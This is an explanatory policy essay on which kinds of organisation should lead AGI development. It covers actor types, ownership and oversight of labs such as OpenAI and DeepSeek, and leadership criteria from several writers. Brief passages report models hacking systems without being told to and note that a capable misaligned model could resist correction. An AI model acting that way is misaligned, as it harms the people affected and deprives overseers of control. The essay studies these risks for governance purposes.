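# Who should build AGI: the kinds of actors in the race and the criteria for choosing a leader

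## What it means to lead an AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it. If one of them succeeds, the system will affect people everywhere, most of whom will have had no part in building it and no vote on whether to build it. Society therefore faces a choice, which it may make by default, about what kind of organisation should be allowed to build AGI. It could be a company, a national government, a body set up by several governments, a university or a charity. Some people think nobody should build it for now.

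Answers in 2026 differ widely. Adam Thierer argued against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and said that every big new technology eventually prompts calls for state ownership. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wanted the state to seize the AI companies because, he argued, their owners hold a weapon of mass destruction. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

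### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term "nebulous" and propose a testable definition: an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten broad mental abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The test measures what one educated person can do, not economic value. A system could therefore pass without a tax lawyer's expertise, or fail because it can't remember the plot of a film even though it could do most paid office work. In deciding who should lead, the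 work a system can do matters more than its test score, because that work would bring its builder money and power.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In the United States, the word gained a second, much broader meaning in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella notes, the order borrows its definition from an existing statute on AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, such as a spam filter, so readers can assume that "Super Intelligence" in a federal document means AI in general. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

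A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so it can lose the label as better models appear. Adam Conner makes this point in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that is critical of the administration.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone may download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them later.

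Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that would occur if AI did most of the work of improving AI. An explosion is uncertain, but the capabilities that could cause one are improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the independent evaluator METR, found fast gains in the abilities used in AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he can hardly imagine humanity keeping control if AI improves itself without any constraint. An explosion would also make the choice of leader matter more, because a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up.

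### Six roles in one word

An AGI project is an organised effort, under one leadership, to build AGI. But "leadership" covers at least six roles, and different bodies can hold them. For example, a state that wants a new fighter jet might hire a private defence contractor to build it.

| Role | Who holds it in the case of the jet |
|---|---|
| Owning the project | The contractor's shareholders, who own the firm and its factories |
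| Paying for it | The state, out of taxes |
| Running the research | The contractor's engineers and managers |
| Choosing what the product should do (for AI, what to train the system to do) | The air force, which sets the range, speed and weapons |
| Being able to stop it | The government, which can cancel the order or forbid sales abroad |
| Receiving the gains | The shareholders, who take the profit, and the country, which gets the defence |

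The lead developer is the organisation that runs the most advanced AGI project, whoever owns, pays for or oversees it. An organisation can build AGI without deciding how it is used, just as a defence contractor builds a fighter jet without deciding how the country fights. A person who wants a company to be the lead developer may therefore still want a government to have the power to stop the project.

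The United States already divides the roles this way in 2026. Companies own the leading projects, and their staff run the research. The government is a customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

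The state can also keep a model from the public. On 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier AI that disclaimed any intention to create a mandatory licence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI innovation and security describes the order's voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Later that month, when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The administration cleared the broad launch in July.

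The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. The think tank is critical of the president, and a few weeks of events are limited evidence of a "system". But the trade newsletter Transformer took a similar view. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The June episode does at least show that a government can take a model off the market without owning any part of the company that made it.

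Taking a model off the market is a smaller power than stopping a project. The public lost access to Mythos and Fable for a time, but Anthropic still produced newer versions of Fable within months. This difference would matter most in an intelligence explosion, because the models doing the damage or making the breakthroughs might be ones that a developer uses only internally. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally, and it would let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which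 is a long time at the current rate of progress.

Companies still mainly decide what to train a model to do. The government has begun to influence that choice as a buyer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep what he calls "woke AI" out of the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a science programme. Conner fears that officials could go further and secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of its release. He gives no example of this happening, but warns that an unpublished approval process would permit it.

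Oversight can be divided further. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), each company is to keep internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The auditors can find and report faults, but under the accord it is up to each company's own board to act on the reports.

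The jet is a poor guide to the gains from AGI, because a contractor's profit on an aeroplane is small next to the national economy. AGI could by definition do nearly all intellectual work, so whoever had the rights to it could collect a large part of what employers now pay people for that work. A plan that settles who runs the research but postpones deciding how to distribute the gains omits much of what people care about.

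### Why the choice matters

The case for caring who leads an AGI project rests on a few dangers that would be greater under some leaders than others. If every candidate would build the same system in the same way, there would be little point in arguing over the choice.

One risk is accidents from misalignment. A model with unintended aims could do serious harm that nobody ordered, and a sufficiently capable one could resist correction. A milder form of the problem has already appeared outside the laboratory. The Center for American Progress refers to numerous recently disclosed incidents in which models hacked systems without being told to, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to watch for this behaviour. The leader decides how long to test a model before using it, and whether to stop after a worrying result or patch the model and continue.

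A person who wants to do harm can misuse a model that works as intended. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, lists help with cyber, chemical, biological and radiological attacks as forms of misuse. The risk became more pressing in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weak points, so the leader's decisions about who gets access, and in what order, strongly affect whether attackers or defenders benefit. How well the leader guards the model's weights also matters, because a thief who copies them can remove the developer's safeguards.

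Concentration of power is a danger even if the model works perfectly and no criminal gets hold of it. Rulers and owners today depend on many other people, such as officials, soldiers and employees, who can refuse to cooperate. AGI could make much of that cooperation unnecessary. In a smaller example from Conner, an administration that controls early access to new models could declare the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, and nobody would know if the rules were unpublished. His example is a government, but a company's owners could favour their friends in the same way, with fewer legal duties to explain themselves.

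A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to shorten its tests and put off dealing with its doubts. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty, arguing that reckless competition is making it more likely that humans will lose control of AI. Companies also compete for customers and investors, which puts much the same pressure on release dates even if, as some writers argue, countries are not racing.

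Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. A single secret government project might keep its model weights secure and face little commercial pressure, but it would concentrate a great deal of power in very few hands. Having a dozen companies compete would spread that power more widely while increasing the pressure to rush. Much of the disagreement about who should lead arises because people rank these dangers differently.

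### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the race. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it shares first place with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on another index, from the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that Gemini 4 put Google nearer the top in October than it had been since February. Chinese developers of open-weight models are some months behind. Raschka puts their best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The gap depends on what is measured. Epoch puts open-weight models six to seven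 months behind in cybersecurity, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites a general index on which Kimi scored 55 in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. All these comparisons cover public models, and the companies may have better ones in private. No public model can yet replace a skilled employee in all their work. Hong tried six of them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its staff.

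No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. The closest effort in the United States is the Genesis Mission, through which the Department of Energy funds uses of AI in science. Its recent awards went to projects in areas such as chemical separation and underground geology, which are far from an attempt to build AGI. A secret programme is possible, but the US military's agreements with eight outside companies suggest that it currently buys its most advanced AI from them.

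## The kinds of participant and how they have been counted

The companies at the frontier are a small part of the field. Many other organisations build, pay for or supply AI, and they fall into four broad kinds: state, corporate, academic and independent. These labels describe who runs the work, and running it is only one of the roles in leading a project.

### Four broad kinds

State participants include ministries, armed forces and state laboratories. Ministries mostly pay others to do research, as the US Department of Energy does through the Genesis Mission. Armed forces mostly buy finished systems, and some also fund basic research at universities. State laboratories build models themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, makes the open-weight Falcon models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are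 comparable bodies in China.

Corporate participants differ in who may own them and in what their directors must consider. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company such as Alphabet, which owns Google, or the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which trade in Hong Kong. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is private, so its owners decide who else may invest. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Such a company can be private or listed, because the term describes only its directors' duties.

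Academic participants are universities and public research institutes. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the open-weight language model Apertus in 2025 after training it on a public supercomputer. Inria, France's national institute for computer science, is harder to classify because it is a state body whose researchers publish and teach much as university staff do.

The independent group is the most mixed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, builds the Olmo models and publishes their training code and data along with the weights. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to make an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, and later became a nonprofit. A decentralised training network splits one training run among computers in many places, which may have different owners. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated such a run across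 three continents and produced a model with 10 billion weights. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, puts the largest reported models at around a trillion. Individuals work on an even smaller scale. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published code in 2025 that one person could use to train a simple chatbot for about $100.

### Those who shape the race without building models

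Some of the most influential participants do not need to train a model. A few chip makers decide who gets scarce hardware. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could therefore delay nearly every AGI project at once.

Cloud providers own the data centres where most developers rent compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also train their own models. Google designs its own chips and has invested in its rival Anthropic, so one company can be a competitor, a supplier and a part-owner at the same time.

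Investors supply the money, but their influence depends on the terms they accept. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's operating company in October 2025 but appoints none of its directors. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, and others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They usually depend on developers for access. They can warn about a model but have no power of their own to stop it.

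### Two early surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Seth Baum compiled in 2017, was the first list of the world's AGI projects made for people interested in policy rather than technical design. Baum searched journals, conference proceedings, older technical surveys and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. He recorded each project's country, size, type of institution, stated goals and any military connections, as well as whether it published its code and how seriously it engaged with safety. Most of the projects were in companies or universities.

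Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search that added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even a blog post, and found 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries.

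Almost all of the rise from 45 to 72 came from the better search. When the team applied the new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then. The mix did change somewhat. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of projects at private corporations rose from 32 to 39, while the number at academic institutions fell from 21 to 15, mostly because the professors in charge retired or moved to other work.

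By 2020, a little over half of the projects were based at least partly in a private corporation. Listed companies and nonprofits had six each, government bodies had three, and seven projects had no institution behind them. These figures add up to more than 72 because four projects fell under two types. One was OpenAI, which already had both a nonprofit and a for-profit part.

Only nine projects had identifiable military links. The researchers defined a link broadly enough to include university groups that had military funding for basic research, and most of the nine were such groups. The low number is weaker evidence of military absence than it seems, because the researchers could rule out military ties for only two projects and could not tell for the other 61. They found no sign of any military pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose, but noted that their search would not have detected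 a classified programme.

Fitzgerald and colleagues used only published information and searched mainly in English, so they treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound. They acknowledge that they also relied on what projects said about themselves. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 were at least partly in companies. The researchers also had to judge what counts as an AGI project, and they warn that others could sort the same evidence differently.

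Two features of the survey's method matter more now than they did in 2020. It left out projects that worked only on deep learning (training large neural networks on data) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey one by one. All of today's frontier models come from deep learning, so the survey excluded much of the work that led to them. It also gave every project one entry, whether it was DeepMind or a hobbyist on GitHub, although the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Half of the listed AGI projects were in private corporations, but for these reasons that share is weak evidence of where most of the work was going on.

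Even the measure of size was a poor guide to which projects would lead. The four largest in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. Both brain projects have since ended without producing anything close to AGI, while DeepMind and OpenAI became leading AI developers. The team also found no large government projects and suggested that governments might act mainly as regulators of private work, which is still roughly the position in 2026.

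### Counting models instead of projects

Newer counts are based on who has produced important models rather than who is trying to build AGI. The most widely used data come from Epoch AI. Using a February 2026 copy of these data, Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025. Industry alone made 87 of them, or 92%. Industry and academia made five together, academia alone made one, and two fell into a residual category. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

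Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as "notable" if it meets at least one of five criteria: it improves on the best previous result, is highly cited, has over a million monthly users, is historically significant, or cost over a million dollars to train. Companies can meet the cost criterion more easily than university departments can. The citation criterion favors university departments, but it takes years to collect the more than 1,000 citations that Epoch AI's *AI Models* database requires. An academic model from 2025 may therefore qualify later, and the totals for past years change as Epoch adds entries.

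A model's sector depends on its authors' employers. Epoch calls a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of the authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia, so a model with three quarters of its authors from a company and the rest from a university would not qualify. This helps to explain why academia as a sector has only one notable model for 2025, although the count by organisation lists four for Tsinghua University and three for the University of Illinois. Universities contributed to more of the year's notable models than the sector total suggests, though usually alongside other organisations.

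The 2020 survey covered projects that aimed at AGI, including those that had produced little, while Epoch's 2025 count covers finished models built for any purpose. The difference between academia's share in the survey (a fifth) and in the count (a hundredth) therefore doesn't show that its share collapsed. A better comparison uses only Epoch's data, in which industry's share has risen steadily for a decade.

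These figures don't measure who is ahead in the race to AGI, partly because they omit models that companies or militaries keep secret. Epoch compiles its list by hand from public information, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census.

The count also ignores scale. Ai2's one notable model of 2025 counts the same as xAI's Grok 4, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights as one of Ai2's recent models. Epoch separately classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This category comes closer to identifying the organisations that could build AGI soon, although it measures training compute rather than capability.

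State influence is harder still to see in the data. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists six labels for an organisation: industry, academia, research collective, nonprofit, and two kinds of collaboration between industry and academia. None is for governments, so a model from a state laboratory has to go under another label, and a company that takes government money is labelled industry. Our World in Data showed the same six labels in June 2026.

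Our World in Data last updated its copy of Epoch's data on 26 November and marks 2026 as incomplete, so 2025 is the latest full year.

### Why single labels fail

The table sorts five developers by role, as the earlier table did for the fighter jet, and also shows who appoints each developer's head. The column on halting training covers only each developer's own organisation, because a government may be able to intervene in any of them by law.

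| Developer | Who owns it | Who pays | Who appoints the head | Who can halt training | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In October 2025: a nonprofit foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% | Investors and customers | The company's board, whose members the foundation appoints | Managers and the board; a foundation committee can also block a model's release | All shareholders, including the foundation |
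| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet, mostly from advertising | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's shareholders |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with outside investors since 2026 | Liang, companies, venture funds and state funds | Liang, who controls the company and runs it himself | Liang | Liang and the investors, though it still makes a loss |
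| Technology Innovation Institute | The government of Abu Dhabi | The government of Abu Dhabi | The government, through its research council | The government and the institute's managers | The government, through companies that sell the technology |
| Ai2 | Nobody, as it is a nonprofit | Donors, the US government and Nvidia | Its board | Its board and managers | Nobody, as it may not pay out profits |

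OpenAI can be classified as a corporate project or a nonprofit one, depending on whether the criterion is ownership or formal control. Its staff work for a company whose shareholders expect a return, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a minority stake. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time.

The charity also has a financial interest in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it gave about $41 million in grants that year. If the foundation blocked a profitable model, it would reduce the value of its main asset. It has had more to gain from high profits since October 2025, when the company abolished the limits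 on what investors could earn. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that under the old rules, profits above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. The foundation now receives its share in the same way as other investors.

The power to halt training is the least certain entry in OpenAI's row. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to stop a release. That right would not necessarily let the committee stop the company from training a model for internal use.

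Google DeepMind is the easiest of the five to classify, because Alphabet holds every power in its row. The public has less say in Alphabet than the label "listed company" suggests. Anyone may buy its shares, but its two founders have about half of the votes through a special class of stock, so spreading the ownership of an AGI project widely would not by itself spread control.

The Technology Innovation Institute is just as clearly a state body, but it publishes the weights of many of its models and cannot recall them. A state that owns a laboratory therefore doesn't necessarily control the models made there.

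Ai2 has no owner, but it needs compute. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised it $152 million to build open models for science. An independent laboratory can therefore rely on the government for its budget and on Nvidia for its hardware. The arrangement doesn't give either of them control of Ai2, but either could slow its work by withdrawing support.

### Chinese developers and the state

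China's leading AI developers are separate companies that compete with one another, though writers on the AI race often treat "China" as a single participant. Alibaba and Tencent are large listed firms, Zhipu AI and MiniMax are newer listed ones, and DeepSeek is private. The Chinese state influences all of them through money, law and the Communist Party, but this is different from running their research.

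Liang, a hedge fund billionaire who had refused outside investment in DeepSeek for years, was the biggest backer of the funding round it closed in June 2026. He put in about 20 billion yuan of a total of more than 50 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. A state takeover had seemed possible before the round closed. In May, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the company's first outside cheque had come from the Chinese government, and there was speculation that a large state chip fund would lead the round.

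The reported terms of the deal come from unnamed sources. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed, received no votes and could not sell for five years. The only outside investor exempted was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights. It paid only 1 billion yuan, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which would buy about 0.3% of the company at the valuation of roughly 330 billion yuan. The state therefore has a formal vote but far too few shares to outvote Liang.

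Such small stakes have a precedent. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is a major AI developer. The investor also gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A holding this small brings in almost no money, so its purpose is presumably access and influence.

State money played a larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), 27% of it from state capital, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, an article in the Chinese technology publication TMTPost. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state investors' money would amount to a stake of less than 5% in DeepSeek. State involvement may be higher than these figures suggest, because the article counts the chip maker SMIC, which has large state shareholders, as a technology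 company.

Chinese developers have fewer alternatives to this money than American ones do. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investors from backing Chinese AI companies. Sales do not make up for this, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Even so, DeepSeek got nearly three quarters of its October funding from other sources.

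The Chinese state has legal powers over AI companies whether or not it owns shares in them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that can influence opinion. The chatbot's output must also reflect "core socialist values". Beijing can put pressure on individual researchers too. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* describes DeepSeek as a state-favoured project whose staff have faced travel restrictions, which make it harder for them to leave for a foreign rival.

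The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, and China's Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, requires firms to provide what these organisations need for their activities. The law gives party organisations in state-owned companies a formal role in discussing major business decisions. It gives those in private companies no such role, although a founder who depends on permits and state-backed suppliers has good reason to listen to them.

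None of this proves that Beijing directs DeepSeek's research. Liang told investors during the first funding round that he remained committed to AGI, and he arranged the deal to keep control of the company's direction. But the state has the means to intervene without a majority of the shares or a formal takeover.

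## Criteria for judging who should lead

Knowing that an organisation is a company or a state laboratory isn't enough to judge whether it would run an AGI project well. Several writers have listed qualities to look for. One was advising a researcher on what kind of project would be worth joining, another was looking back on his time at OpenAI, and the rest were thinking about public policy. Their lists overlap enough to combine into one set of tests.

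### What a good project needs

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. Yudkowsky thought that no such project existed. His answer, which came out five years later as Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), has six parts:

- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control, including the whole board, understand how hard and dangerous it is to make an AGI pursue the aims its developers intend.
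- Research closure: the project can keep its discoveries from outsiders, and shares them internally only with staff who need them.
- Operational security: spies cannot copy the code.
- Common good commitment: leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of people today and to the long-term future.
- Alignment mindset: everyone expects the safety problem to be extremely difficult, and a person who can invent new safety measures leads the technical work and has the authority to insist on them.
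- Resources: the project has enough researchers, money and compute to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

Yudkowsky grades each dimension as token, improving or adequate, and three of them also have an "excellent" level. A project has token security if strangers can't wander through the building. Its security counts as improving if it encrypts its files and an amateur couldn't steal them. Adequate security means that a major government couldn't take the code unnoticed without an unusual effort, which requires strict background checks and a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. Excellent security is military-grade, and Yudkowsky doubts that a project should seek it because he would find it hard to trust any organization with that much force.

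These demands are high because of the scenario Yudkowsky thought most likely, in which the leading project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could safely use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards and make the system far more powerful, so a single leak could be fatal. Someone who expects many similar systems to arrive gradually has less reason to insist on secrecy and a long lead. Yudkowsky also cared so much about the first operators' values because he thought they would have to police everyone else's AGI, which would give them a veto over all later uses.

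His list depends heavily on having the right people in command. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders was more concerned with what happens when those people are wrong. He worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, resigned, and wrote his eight principles in 2024 with the Manhattan Project in mind.

Two of the principles cover decisions that could end in disaster. The first is to seek the broadest legitimate authority available, and at least to involve people who have no money or power at stake. The second is to impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders suggests that benefits of 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, but ten times might be.

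He also ranks the evidence a developer might offer that a system is safe. Mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A more realistic standard is a "safety case", an argument, broadly accepted by the scientific community and supported by tests, that dangerous behaviour can't happen. Thorough testing that fails to find dangerous abilities ranks lower. Patching one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause ranks lower still, and "vibes" rank last. Saunders considers such patching unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

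The other six principles concern races. Saunders considers a developer to be racing if it does something harmful because it believes the world would be better off if it won than if a rival did. Such a developer should write down the conditions under which it would stop, and keep checking how close its rivals actually are. It should weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the danger of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. Saunders would also deny power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable. Under the last principle, individual employees should notice when they can no longer uphold the others, and the safest default is then to leave.

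### What outsiders can expect

A project could satisfy most of these conditions and still leave the rest of the world with no share in the results. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) discuss this problem at length in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those are, rather than arguing for one political philosophy. They arrive at twelve aims under four headings.

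Under the efficiency criterion, they want progress to be safe, reasonably quick and orderly. They also want some actor to be able to take drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, if needed to prevent a global catastrophe.

Their first aim under allocation is that everyone should benefit, because everyone bears the risk. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill her, fairness requires that she receive a share of the gains if it goes well. The second aim is that those in charge be at least a little generous, which could do a lot of good in a very rich world. They estimate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would give every person $40,000 a year. Whether the rich gave anything at all would then matter more than whether they gave 1% or 10%. The third aim is continuity,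 which includes preventing unnecessary concentration of wealth and power.

The population heading covers how to treat digital minds, if any turn out to be sentient, and limits on how fast people create them. Under the process heading, Bostrom and his co-authors want decision-makers who are wise and technically competent, can act quickly, and can adapt old rules to new circumstances.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher Will MacAskill, puts its criteria in rough order of importance. It uses a strict definition of AGI: AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill designed a treaty organisation around five criteria:

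1. The project is politically feasible.
2. It has at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. This would let it slow down during an intelligence explosion, when even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, and would make the model weights easier to protect.
3. No single country ends up controlling superintelligence, which reduces the risk of a world dictatorship.
4. Countries outside the project gain from it, so they have less reason to steal the weights or race.
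5. It avoids making major decisions permanent where possible.

MacAskill thinks most of the value would come from the monopoly and from stopping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could accept a superintelligent AI in a limited governing role. His framework is for judging an AI system, but most of it also applies to human developers. It sets six conditions, and a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. The system must have legitimate authority and be accountable. People must be able to correct it or shut it down. It must not have unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if it never uses that power. It should decide only what lower levels of government cannot, and its failure should not bring down everything else.

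Rost first tests each condition on an existing institution. Central banks do fairly well on accountability because they publish their minutes, they answer questions from legislators, and their leaders can be replaced. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost finds that a superintelligent authority would fail at least four of the six conditions. He also finds that its checks would tend to fail together, because they all depend on overseers being able to judge its work for themselves. A human-run AGI project could have the same problem if its regulators relied on the developer to explain its own models.

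### Eight tests

Combining the lists gives eight tests that apply to any kind of body.

| Test | Question | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Can it build and run frontier models? | A recent frontier model, or the staff and compute to make one |
| Safety practice | Does it find and fix dangerous behaviour in time? | A safety case that independent experts accept, tests before internal use, and a record of delaying models after bad results |
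| Security | Can it keep a hostile state from taking its weights? | Skilled outsiders stage realistic attacks and fail |
| Ability to pause | Would it actually stop? | Written stopping conditions, named people with the power to halt work, a plan for idle staff, and a real or practice pause |
| Accountability | Can outsiders make it answer for its actions? | An outside body with the power to see its reasoning, question its leaders and penalise or remove them |
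| Legitimacy | Do the people at risk have a say? | Approval from elected legislatures, public debate, a role for other countries, and decision-makers with no financial stake |
| Shared benefit | Will outsiders receive part of the gains? | A legal entitlement that states who receives how much, and when |
| Feasibility | Could it take the lead in time? | Support from those who control the necessary money, chips and laws |

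How a leader would treat digital minds is not a separate criterion, because no kind of actor has an obvious advantage in treating them well. MacAskill's concern about permanent decisions falls mainly under accountability, because an outside body that can replace the leaders can also reverse their choices.

Some of this evidence already exists for companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine of them, using 37 indicators and a panel of seven experts. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. People who disagree with the statement would not count an endorsement in a company's favour. But much of the index covers practical matters, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, that are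 relevant whatever one thinks of a ban.

Security is the hardest test to check from outside. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, so the institute could not assess it. More generally, the institute had to assume that official reports were true, and it had difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that simply publishes little.

A public promise is weak evidence of a developer's ability to pause. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments put a lasting alternative in place.

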